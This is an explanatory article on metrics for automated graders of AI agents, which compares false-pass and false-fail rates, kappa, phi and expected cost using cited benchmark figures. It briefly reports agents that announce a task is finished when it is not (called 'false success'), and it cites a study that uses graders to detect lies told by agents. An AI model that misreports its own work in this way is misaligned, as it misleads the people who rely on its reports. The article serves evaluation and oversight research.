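# Choosing metrics for automated graders of AI agents when false passes and false fails have different costs

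## Pass and fail verdicts and the two ways they can be wrong

An automated grader is a program that examines what an AI system has produced and returns a verdict of pass or fail. Developers rely on graders most when they test AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools, editing files and changing records. A developer who wants to know whether a new version of an agent handles refunds more reliably than the old one needs verdicts on hundreds or thousands of runs, and people rarely have time to read every run. A grader can make two kinds of mistake, passing a run that failed or failing a run that succeeded, and one usually does more harm than the other. Yet raw accuracy and Cohen's kappa, two common scores for graders, can be the same for a grader that mostly makes one mistake and a grader that mostly makes the other.

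### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes graders that run code from graders that are language models given instructions. The simplest code-based grader is a test script, which compares an answer with a stored string, runs a program's unit tests, or queries a database after the agent has finished. Scripts are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid work that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found faults in the evaluation, including a check that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After bug fixes and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Rigid grading explains only part of the increase, because some task descriptions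 were also ambiguous and some results were random.

A language-model grader checks the output against a rubric, a written list of what acceptable work must contain, so it can grade free text. It costs more per verdict than a script, needs calibration against human experts, and can give different verdicts on the same work.

Besides an agent's final answer, a grader can read the transcript (the full record of messages, tool calls and intermediate results) or inspect the outcome (the state in which the agent left the files or database). An agent can end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal. A language model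 that reads only the transcript uses much the same signal to infer that the agent finished the task, so it is apt to pass the run.

Some graders therefore examine more evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that receive screenshots from a phone agent's whole run. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that is itself an agent. It opens the files that the tested agent created or changed and judges one rubric criterion at a time.

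The scale of the same benchmark helps explain why graders have displaced human marking. Koc and colleagues ran twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, for a total of 53,100 runs. The language-model grader handled 90 of the tasks, which had 721 criteria in total. With 531 runs of each task, it made roughly 380,000 rulings. Human annotators checked a sample of 290. Human marking remains the standard for calibrating graders, but it is slow and expensive, and often needs experts. Anthropic's developer documentation therefore recommends many automatically graded questions with a slightly noisier signal over a few that people mark by hand.

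### The verdict set against a reference label

Measuring a grader's errors requires a reference label, which is a verdict treated as true. It is usually an expert's judgement or one that several people have agreed on. Wang and colleagues had two to four annotators label each of 931 phone-agent runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, and they resolved disagreements through discussion. An output "truly" passes if its reference label is a pass, though that label may occasionally be wrong.

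Each output falls into one of four cells:

| | Truly passes | Truly fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | correct pass | false pass |
| **Grader fails it** | false fail | correct fail |

Suppose that two graders mark the same 1,000 agent runs, of which 500 truly succeeded. Grader L is lenient and grader S is strict.

| | Truly passes | Truly fails | All verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L passes | 480 | 80 | 560 |
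| L fails | 20 | 420 | 440 |
| S passes | 420 | 20 | 440 |
| S fails | 80 | 480 | 560 |

All the standard measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | outputs that truly pass ÷ all outputs | 50% | 50% |
| False-pass rate | false passes ÷ all outputs that truly fail | 16% | 4% |
| False-fail rate | false fails ÷ all outputs that truly pass | 4% | 16% |
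| Pass precision | correct passes ÷ all the grader's passes | 85.7% | 95.5% |
| Raw accuracy, or raw agreement | correct verdicts ÷ all outputs | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | (raw accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Youden's J | 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | (J + 1) ÷ 2 | 90% | 90% |

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the reference label would agree if each kept its own pass rate but the two were independent. It is 50% for both L and S. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true passes and the accuracy on true fails, which for L are 96% and 84%.

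A grader that gives every output the same verdict has a J of zero, even though it never makes one of the two kinds of error. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked language models to write test scripts and found that some scripts gave every test case in their task a fail, whether it was good or bad. These scripts made no false passes, but they produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false fails in the benchmark's archived records. A high false-fail rate across many tasks may therefore come from a minority of broken scripts.

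The cost ratio is the cost of one false pass divided by the cost of one false fail, where cost can mean money or harm. The break-even cost ratio is the cost ratio at which two graders have the same expected cost. For L and S, it is 1.

Some graders can also return an undecided verdict. Koc and colleagues count a run as not passing if no criterion fails but the grader finds one ambiguous, which in effect moves the run to the fail row. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, compare this rule with dropping such cases and with keeping them as a third class, and get different scores from the same judgements. A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

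### Three denominators for one count of errors

L makes 80 false passes. That is 8% of all 1,000 runs, 16% of the 500 runs that truly failed, and 14.3% of the 560 runs that L passed. Authors use "error rate" for each of these percentages.

These rates behave differently when the agent changes. If L grades a better agent that fails only 100 runs in 1,000, and L still passes 16% of the failures and fails 4% of the successes, it makes 16 false passes. False passes drop from 8% to 1.6% of all runs and from 14.3% to 1.8% of L's passes, although L has not improved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the probability of a false acceptance as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), where W is a wrong output and V is acceptance by the grader. Pr(W) is the agent's failure rate and Pr(V | W) is the grader's false-pass rate. The false-pass rate is the one to use when comparing graders, though another agent's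 failures may be easier or harder to spot.

The name of a published error rate does not reliably indicate its denominator. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a grader that reads the last messages of a customer-service run and decides whether to accept the result. Of 229 runs, 137 truly failed, and the grader accepted 48 of those. They report a "false-pass rate" of 20.96%, which is 48 out of all 229 runs. As a share of the runs that truly failed, it is 35.0%. (The grader rejected 83 of the 137. The counts imply that the other six did not end normally, and the study does not count such runs as accepted.) The 21% may well be the right figure for someone running this particular agent, but it would badly mislead someone considering the grader for a different agent.

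The choice of denominator can reverse which error looks worse. In the check by Koc and colleagues, 278 of the sampled rulings had a reference label, and the grader made 12 false passes and 16 false fails. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that annotators failed (15.8%) and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (7.9%), so it seems too lenient. But as a share of the grader's own verdicts, 12 of its 198 passes were wrong (6.1%) and 16 of its 80 fails were wrong (20%), so its fails seem less trustworthy than its passes. These figures are for single criteria. A run in this benchmark passes only if every criterion passes, and nobody collected human verdicts on whole runs.

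A milder case comes from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering whose grader tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. The paper reports that false fails were 10.8% of all cases. By the same counts, they were 15.0% of the answers that humans accepted and 28.5% of the grader's fail verdicts. The last figure is the one needed to decide whether a person should review every rejected answer.

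How researchers draw the sample determines which of these shares a reader can trust. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, audited 225 answers that the grader had passed and 225 that it had failed, and found 22 false passes and 9 false fails. Because the audit sampled passes and fails separately, readers can trust its shares of wrong verdicts, which were 9.8% of passes and 4.0% of fails. The grader also passed 22 of the 238 incorrect answers in the sample, a false-pass rate of 9.2%, but that rate applies only if the grader passes half of all answers. With the same shares of wrong verdicts, the false-pass rate would be 2.5% if the grader passed a fifth of all answers and 29% if it passed four fifths.

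### A worked case of the confusion

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They studied language models that compare two answers and explain their choice, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the explanations. An explanation passes if it supports the choice. One human annotator labelled 120 explanations to check the grader.

| | Human: supports | Human: does not support |
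|---|---|---|
| **Grader: supports** | 42 | 0 |
| **Grader: does not support** | 10 | 68 |

Li and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 12.8%, which is the share of the grader's negative verdicts that the annotator overturned (10 of 78). A false-negative rate usually means the share of truly positive cases that the grader misses. By that definition the rate is 19.2%, because the grader missed 10 of the 52 truly positive explanations.

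But 19.2% does not describe the grader in ordinary use either. Of 700 explanations, the grader failed 78 and passed 622. The check covered all 78 fails but only 42 passes, so it left out most of the explanations that the grader had rightly passed. If the 580 unchecked passes are as sound as the 42 checked ones, 632 explanations should have passed, and the grader failed 10 of them, about 1.6%. Li and colleagues correct raw agreement in this way, from 91.7% in the sample to an implied 98.6% overall, but they do not correct the false-negative rate.

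The empty false-pass cell warrants more doubt than it gets. Suppose 3% of the 622 passes, about 19 explanations, were wrong. If the 42 checked passes were a random sample, the chance of finding no false passes among them would still be more than one in four. Yet 19 false passes and 68 correct fails would give a false-pass rate of about 22%. The annotator could also see the grader's verdicts, which Li and colleagues acknowledge biases the labels towards agreement with the grader.

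### Which class is "positive"

Much of the literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on which class is called positive. Wang and colleagues count a successful run as positive, so a false positive is a false pass. In safety work, the positive class is usually the violation, so a false positive is a false fail, in which the grader fails an acceptable output.

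*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with 83 violations among 1,000 responses. Judge A misses 20 violations, which are false passes, and flags 133 harmless responses, which are false fails. The paper counts the false fails as false positives because it treats a violation as the positive class.

| Term in the literature | If success is positive | If failure or violation is positive |
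|---|---|---|
| False positive | false pass | false fail |
| False negative | false fail | false pass |
| Recall, or sensitivity | 1 − false-fail rate | 1 − false-pass rate |
| Specificity | 1 − false-pass rate | 1 − false-fail rate |
| Precision | pass precision | share of fail verdicts that are right |

As Collot and colleagues point out, swapping the positive and negative classes only exchanges sensitivity and specificity. J and balanced accuracy therefore stay the same, but precision measures something different. S has a precision of 95.5% and L 85.7% when success is the positive class, but these figures are reversed when failure is the positive class, which makes L look more precise.

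The two sources of confusion can occur together. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a grader to detect lies, so a positive is a lie. It accepts only graders with a kappa of at least 0.70 and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15%, which it defines as the share of the grader's lie labels that human annotators reject. The usual false-positive rate would be the share of honest outputs that the grader labels as lies. The 15% limit does not directly restrict how many lies the grader misses, and only the kappa requirement takes missed lies into account.

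*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools that find software bugs, changes the meaning of "positive" within one validation study. At one stage a positive is a warning that the grader dismisses as a false alarm, and at later stages it is a decision that the grader accepts. This causes no harm because the benchmark reports all four cells of the confusion matrix for every comparison, so readers can recompute the rate they need. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all four cells, or at least precision and recall, because scores that treat both errors alike don't show whether a grader is strict or lenient.

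## What raw accuracy and kappa count and what they leave out

Raw accuracy does not distinguish false passes from false fails. The lenient grader L and the strict grader S each make 100 errors in 1,000 runs, so both score 0.90.

Cohen's kappa also depends on chance agreement. Let t be the true success rate and g the share of outputs that the grader passes. Two independent raters with those pass rates would both pass an output with probability t × g and both fail it with probability (1 − t) × (1 − g), so:

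chance agreement = t × g + (1 − t) × (1 − g)

Chance agreement for L, which passes 56% of the runs, is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. S has the same chance agreement and kappa. When half of the runs truly pass, chance agreement is 0.50 whatever the grader's pass rate, so kappa equals twice the raw accuracy minus 1 and adds no information to it.

### Exchanging false passes and false fails

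Rao and Callison-Burch point out that kappa, like most agreement statistics, does not change when the numbers of false passes and false fails are swapped and the numbers of correct passes and correct fails stay the same. Neither do raw accuracy, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) or the phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones). If L had 20 false passes and 80 false fails instead of 80 and 20, with the same 480 correct passes and 420 correct fails, its accuracy would still be 0.90, kappa 0.80, F1 0.906 and phi 0.806.

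Accuracy and kappa stay the same if you exchange the counts of false passes and false fails, because this is equivalent to swapping the grader's verdicts with the reference labels. Both statistics measure how well the two lists match, regardless of which one is correct. But the harm from a mismatch depends on which list is correct, because that determines whether the error is a false pass or a false fail.

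A developer compares graders on the same runs with the same labels, but the exchange changes the number of runs that should pass from 500 to 560. On a fixed set, a grader with fewer false passes must have more correct fails, and one with more false fails must have fewer correct passes. L and S differ in this way, so their F1 scores differ (0.906 and 0.894).

Raw accuracy still depends only on the number of errors, but kappa can also depend on the mix of false passes and false fails, because the grader's pass rate affects chance agreement. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 runs truly succeed. A grader with 80 false passes and 20 false fails has an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.65. A grader with 20 false passes and 80 false fails has the same accuracy but a kappa of 0.72. If only 200 runs succeed, the first grader's kappa is 0.72 and the second's is 0.65. Swapping the two error counts leaves kappa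 unchanged only when the classes are balanced, as they are for L and S.

Kappa partly reflects the direction of errors, because an error on the rarer class lowers it more. But which class is rarer depends on the sample, so comparing the same graders on a harder benchmark could reverse their order even if the cost of a false pass stayed the same. Weighted versions of kappa allow a separate cost for each kind of disagreement, but the user has to supply those costs.

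### The same grader on easier and harder tasks

Kappa also changes when the grader's error rates stay the same and only the mix of true successes and failures changes. In the table, L always passes 16% of true failures and fails 4% of true successes, and S has these two rates swapped.

| True success rate | L: raw accuracy | L: kappa | S: raw accuracy | S: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.2% | 0.17 | 95.8% | 0.43 |
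| 10% | 85.2% | 0.49 | 94.8% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 94.8% | 0.73 | 85.2% | 0.49 |
| 98% | 95.8% | 0.43 | 84.2% | 0.17 |

As the true success rate rises from 50% to 98%, L's accuracy improves by almost six points while its kappa falls by nearly half. At 98%, L and the reference label both pass nearly everything, so chance agreement is 0.926. That leaves only 0.074 of possible agreement above chance, so a few errors lower kappa sharply. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa, now known as the kappa paradox, in 1990.

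Rao and Callison-Burch give a contrasting example in which only 10 of 100 outputs truly pass. The grader passes five of them, wrongly fails the other five, and correctly fails all 90 bad outputs. Its accuracy is 0.95 and its kappa is about 0.64. A grader that failed everything would have an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of zero. Kappa is useful here because it clearly separates the two graders, whereas their accuracies differ by only five points. But a reader can't tell from either of the first grader's scores that it has a false-fail rate of 50% and a false-pass rate of zero.

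A kappa near zero can also be accurate. *AdversaBench* (2026) searches for prompts that make language models fail, so nearly all of its items are fails. Its three graders agree on 80% to 87% of items, yet the kappas are slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.11. The published percentages fit a set of 30 items (though the benchmark's formula gives 45) on which one grader passed one item, the other two passed three each, and no two graders passed the same item. The graders therefore agreed only on fails, although seven pass verdicts are too few to establish much about them.

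Some researchers respond to the paradox by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement with two substitutes. One is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa), which for two classes is twice the raw accuracy minus 1. The other is Gwet's AC1, which replaces kappa's estimate of chance agreement with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' pass rates. This estimate shrinks as the classes become more lopsided, so AC1 stays high when kappa drops sharply.

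That stability can hide a real disagreement. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice that loses sight of the user's goal, GPT-4.1 flagged 30.9% of cases and Kimi-K2 flagged 20.4%. The paper attributes its modest kappa of 0.593 on a four-level scale partly to this skew. It relies instead on an AC1 of 0.718 for the yes-or-no verdict, which it calls substantial agreement, and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Together, these figures imply that Kimi-K2 flagged only about 55% of the cases that GPT-4.1 flagged, and about 5% of the rest. The implied kappa for the yes-or-no verdict is about 0.55. Much of the shortfall reflects cases that one grader flagged and the other missed, which matter to anyone choosing between the two.

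Pooling a rubric's criteria can create the opposite problem by making kappa too high. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with one easy criterion and one hard one. The grader's kappa is 0.9 on the easy criterion, which 80% of outputs meet, and 0.2 on the hard one, which 5% meet. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but kappa computed on all the verdicts together is about 0.85.

Pooled kappa can be positive even for a grader that never looks at the work. A grader that randomly passed 80% of outputs on the first criterion and 5% on the second would have a kappa of zero on each criterion but about 0.58 on the pooled verdicts, because pooling gives it credit for the difference in pass rates between the criteria. A single kappa for a whole rubric is therefore weak evidence that the grader can tell good work from bad on any one criterion.

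### What phi adds to kappa

Phi has the same numerator as kappa, up to a constant factor, but a different denominator. With t and g as before, the two are related by

kappa ÷ phi = 2√(AB) ÷ (A + B), where A = t(1 − g) and B = g(1 − t)

The ratio is 1 when t equals g and smaller otherwise, so a gap between kappa and phi means that the grader's pass rate differs from the reference label's. The gap is easy to overlook. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the grader passes 60% of outputs and the reference label passes 50%, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. The gap also doesn't show whether the grader passes too many outputs or too few. It is the same for L and S, although L's pass rate is six points too high and S's is six points too low. Reporting the two pass rates side by side is simpler and shows both the size and the direction of the difference.

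On pass/fail data, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall tau-b correlations and the Matthews correlation coefficient all equal phi. Listing several of them in a validation table therefore adds no evidence beyond listing one.

Rao and Callison-Burch also audited how 24 papers on language-model graders report agreement. By their coding, 11 of the papers mainly concern graded scores, seven comparisons between outputs, two panels of graders and one several categories. Only three mainly concern pass/fail verdicts. Most of the papers use a statistic that suits the scale, with rank correlations for graded scores and accuracy, win rate, F1 or kappa for the rest. They almost never present their treatment of ties, refusals and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice.

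In a worked example with 100 judgements, dropping undecided verdicts gives a kappa of 0.416, counting them as fails gives 0.394, and treating them as a third class gives 0.370. The audit is small and not meant to be comprehensive, so its proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. It suggests, though, that someone validating a pass/fail grader will find few good examples to follow.

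### How much of the gap is chance

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest comparison of raw accuracy with kappa. They tested 21 language models from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgements in 118 runs. The models chose the better of two answers, so their errors are not false passes or false fails. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human preferences, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below raw accuracy (called "exact match" in the paper). The grader with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw accuracy of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

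Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well graders discriminate. Some difference is unavoidable, because the two formulas give

raw accuracy − kappa = error rate × chance agreement ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is lower than raw accuracy for any grader that makes mistakes. When chance agreement is 0.50, the gap equals the error rate, so it is 0.10 for L and S.

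Chance correction alone does not explain the size of the gap between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third, since a verdict can be the first answer, the second or a tie. With that much chance agreement, an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78, but they report kappas near 0.48. The average error rate was about 17%, so chance correction should produce a gap of roughly 8 points, but the average gap was 38.6 points. The most likely explanation is that exact match leaves out the comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, most of the gap comes from ties that the graders got wrong.

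The practical warning still holds, since a grader advertised as 85% accurate may do much worse on the full set. But the 38.6 points don't measure how much credit graders receive for lucky guesses.

The averages on two other benchmarks were smaller, at 23.7 points on JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct answers) and about 10 on RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). The RewardBench figure is close to what chance correction alone would give. The experimenters randomised the order of the answers, which balances the classes, and with balanced classes chance correction lowers the score by about the error rate, which averaged about 9%.

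A grader's agreement with itself is an even weaker guide. Norman and colleagues ran graders repeatedly on the same items and found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992. But it favoured answers in one position by 19 points on MT-Bench, and its kappa with the reference labels on JudgeBench was only 0.289.

### A high score from passing nearly everything

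*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore, provides the clearest case of accuracy hiding a one-sided grader for pass/fail verdicts. The study gave 14 language models 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had each model write feedback to help the student fix the mistakes. All 14 models then graded the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, 5,973 items in all, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid. The study did not test whether graders can spot a faulty program.

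Most of the graders recognised more than 96% of the valid items but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false-fail rates were below 4% and their false-pass rates above 75%. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the research group's summary, describes such a grader as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

A grader exactly at those two limits would have a raw accuracy of about 91% on this data, which many developers would accept. A grader that passed every item without reading it would score 92%. Kappa reveals the weakness of both graders much better, at about 0.24 for the grader at the limits and zero for the one that passes everything. PABAK and AC1 do not reveal it, since the grader that passes everything would score 0.85 and 0.92 on them.

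Kappa is much less helpful for choosing among the graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the most invalid items, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones. By the same arithmetic, its accuracy is about 82% and its kappa about 0.22. So a grader that catches fewer than half as many invalid items has an accuracy nine points higher and practically the same kappa. A teacher's choice between the two should depend on whether showing students wrong advice is worse than withholding good advice.

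Combining graders only partly helped. Jain and colleagues found that the majority verdict of all 14 graders caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting an item when at least four graders marked it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still recognising 95.5% of the valid items. They also used the human labels to estimate each grader's two error rates and correct its counts. This reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 percentage points, but did not change individual verdicts.

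The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and about 9.7% of their verdicts were missing or unusable before repair, so its error rates should not be applied to current graders. But any grader, old or new, can miss most bad outputs and still have high accuracy when bad outputs are rare.

### High agreement with uneven error rates

A recent, much stronger grader shows the same limitation in milder form. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks involving drawings, charts and scans, used a grader that is itself an agent running on GPT-6 Luna. The grader opens the files the tested agent produced, views them as images, inspects their contents with code, and passes or fails each rubric criterion.

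To check the grader, three domain experts independently graded one piece of work from each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. The grader marked each piece three times and agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criterion verdicts. Agreement expected by chance was 57.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.91. Many researchers follow a scale on which a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

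Singh and colleagues also published the two error rates, with the experts' majority verdict as the reference label.

| | Share of all criteria | Rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 2.4% | 7.1% of criteria that experts failed | 3.6% to 11.4% |
| False fails | 1.4% | 2.1% of criteria that experts passed | 1.2% to 3.1% |

The false-pass rate is more than three times the false-fail rate, but readers can't infer this from the accuracy of 96.2% or the kappa of 0.91. If 1.4% of all the grader's verdicts had been false passes and 2.4% had been false fails instead, its accuracy would have been the same and its kappa would have changed by about 0.001, but its false-pass rate would have been about 4%.

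The two errors also had different causes. False passes mostly came from leniency in borderline cases, such as when the right value appeared somewhere in the work but the agent had not committed to it as its answer. False fails came from matching text or structure too strictly, or from reading the code of an interactive page without running it. A developer would therefore have to change different instructions to reduce each type of error.

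Even a false-fail rate of 2.1% matters if one failed criterion fails the whole task. MKA rubrics average 71 criteria, so if errors are independent, flawless work would receive at least one false fail about 78% of the time. Singh and colleagues instead score the weighted share of criteria met, so one false fail doesn't fail the task. They also caution that the agreement check concentrated on the more important criteria and kept a balanced mix of passes and fails, so the agreement figure may not hold for minor formatting criteria.

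### Where no label is authoritative

The case for kappa is strongest on tasks where competent people disagree. If two experts would give different verdicts on the same work, there is no agreed correct verdict against which to count false passes. A developer can still check whether the grader disagrees with experts more than the experts do with one another. Kappa suits this comparison because it treats both raters alike, which is appropriate when neither is the authority. Its dependence on the mix of outputs also distorts the comparison less, because the experts and the grader all mark the same items.

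*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, presents a benchmark built on this idea. Three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and the average kappa between annotators was 0.801. The researchers then computed the average kappa between each of 54 models and the same annotators, and placed 27 models in the top tier. Of these, 23 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and four agreed slightly better, the highest with a kappa of 0.813.

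Han and colleagues prefer kappa to correlation because correlation doesn't show when a grader is consistently too harsh. In their example, a grader that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. The classification needs some caution because it measures each model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, which are estimated from only three pairs of annotators.

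*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses kappa for a similar reason. Its grader gives marks on a scale, and kappa measures agreement on whether an answer reaches the pass mark, which a high correlation between marks would not guarantee. The benchmark treats the reliability of human reviewers as the ceiling for the grader.

Collot and colleagues reply that agreement statistics measure whether two annotators are consistent, while a developer choosing a grader usually wants to know whether it is right. They consider correcting for chance irrelevant once the truth is known. They accept raw accuracy for graders that compare two answers, because the classes are naturally balanced, but not for pass/fail grading, where the classes are usually unbalanced.

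The reply is persuasive when the reference labels are reliable. MKA's experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts, so it makes sense to treat their majority as the truth and count errors against it. On the phone-agent runs of Wang and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, so the reply is less persuasive there. Even when the truth is known, chance correction has one use: it exposes a grader that gives every output the same verdict. But balanced accuracy also exposes such a grader, and it doesn't change with the true success rate.

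The safety example from Collot and colleagues shows how choosing a grader by kappa can go wrong. Judge A misses 20 of the 83 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags only 69. Judge B has the higher raw accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.85, and correcting for chance does not change the order, with kappas of 0.42 for B and 0.38 for A. Yet judge B passes 43% of the violations, compared with 24% for judge A. A developer who considers a wrongly flagged harmless response as bad as a missed violation might prefer judge B, but a team screening for dangerous outputs would probably want judge A.

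## Weighing false passes against false fails by expected cost

The choice between judges A and B depends on how much each kind of error matters. Expected cost makes that weighting explicit by combining a grader's two error rates with the cost of each kind of error and the share of outputs that truly succeed.

### Cost per output

Multiplying the probability of each error by its cost and adding the two gives:

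expected cost per output = (cost of a false pass) × (1 − true success rate) × (false-pass rate) + (cost of a false fail) × (true success rate) × (false-fail rate)

Provost and Fawcett use the same formula in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* for any program that sorts cases into two classes. Only the ratio of the two costs affects which grader has the lower expected cost, so we can let a false fail cost one unit. In 1,000 runs, the lenient grader L made 80 false passes and 20 false fails, and the strict grader S made 20 false passes and 80 false fails.

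| Cost ratio | L: cost of 1,000 runs | S: cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 36 | 84 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 420 | 180 |

At a cost ratio of 5, S has less than half the expected cost of L, although the two have the same accuracy, kappa and balanced accuracy. At a ratio of 1/5, L has the lower expected cost.

The break-even cost ratio comes from counting how the errors differ. S makes 60 more false fails than L and avoids 60 false passes, so S is cheaper if one false pass costs more than 60 ÷ 60 = 1 false fail. In general:

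break-even cost ratio = extra false fails of the stricter grader ÷ extra false passes of the more lenient one

If one grader makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is cheaper at every cost ratio and there is no break-even.

Correct verdicts cost nothing in this formula, so the cost of an error has to be the difference that the wrong verdict makes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how easily people mix up baselines when setting these costs. A published dataset of German loan applicants came with a table that charges 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and nothing for correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same entry, and the profit on a good loan should appear as a gain from approving it. The two tables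 lead to the same decisions because they differ by a fixed amount for every good applicant, but only Elkan's tracks the bank's money. Like the published table, the formula above measures loss compared with perfect decisions, in this case those of a perfect grader, so it doesn't show whether the agent is worth running.

The formula also treats all false passes as equally bad. In MKA, the Google DeepMind benchmark, most of the grader's false passes were borderline cases, and passing those presumably does less harm than passing work that is plainly wrong. If two graders miss different kinds of failure, the formula should use a separate average cost of a false pass for each.

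### The true success rate of the intended use

The true success rate in the formula has to be the rate among the outputs the grader will handle in use, which may be very different from the rate in the labelled set used to check it. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) distinguish the share of each class in the training data, in the test data and in deployment, and state that only the deployment share belongs in the calculation. In one of their examples, a standard set of DNA sequences, half of the cases are positive, although the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20.

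People who check graders often balance their labelled sets, because a set with few failures gives a poor estimate of the false-pass rate. This is harmless if the developer takes only the two error rates from the set and supplies the true success rate separately. Suppose that L and S keep their error rates but grade an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs. In 1,000 runs, L makes 16 false passes and 36 false fails, while S makes 4 and 144. S makes 108 more false fails than L and 12 fewer false passes, so the break-even cost ratio rises from 1 to 9. At a cost ratio of 5, L now has the lower expected cost, at 116 units against 164 for S.

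An improvement in the agent can therefore change which grader a team should use, even if the graders and the costs stay the same. When the agent produces fewer bad outputs and more good ones, a stricter grader prevents fewer false passes and causes more false fails. The calculation assumes that both graders' error rates carry over to the new agent's outputs.

### Two safety judges and a break-even ratio of 4

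In the safety example from Collot and colleagues, with 83 violations among 1,000 responses, judge A makes 20 false passes and 133 false fails, while judge B makes 36 false passes and 69 false fails. Judge A makes 16 fewer false passes but 64 more false fails, so it has the lower expected cost only if a false pass costs more than four times as much as a false fail.

A team could also use no judge. Passing everything produces 83 false passes, and failing everything produces 917 false fails. The table shows which of the four options has the lowest expected cost at each cost ratio, first with the labelled set's violation rate and then with a rate of 1%, which might be closer to that of ordinary traffic.

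| Cheapest option | 8.3% of responses are violations | 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | ratio below 1.5 | ratio below 13 |
| Judge B | 1.5 to 4 | 13 to 36 |
| Judge A | 4 to 39 | 36 to 351 |
| Fail everything | above 39 | above 351 |

Collot and colleagues call A the superior judge and write that F1, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) and accuracy "would have picked the wrong Judge B". This is too strong as a general claim. They want to compare how often different models commit violations, and A may well be better for that, because the argument for J is about estimating rates. If the verdict decides whether a user sees a response, B is the better judge at a cost ratio of 3 and A at a cost ratio of 10. When the violation rate is 1%, B is better even at a ratio of 30. Collot and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations section, where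 they note that safety teams may prioritise very high recall on violations.

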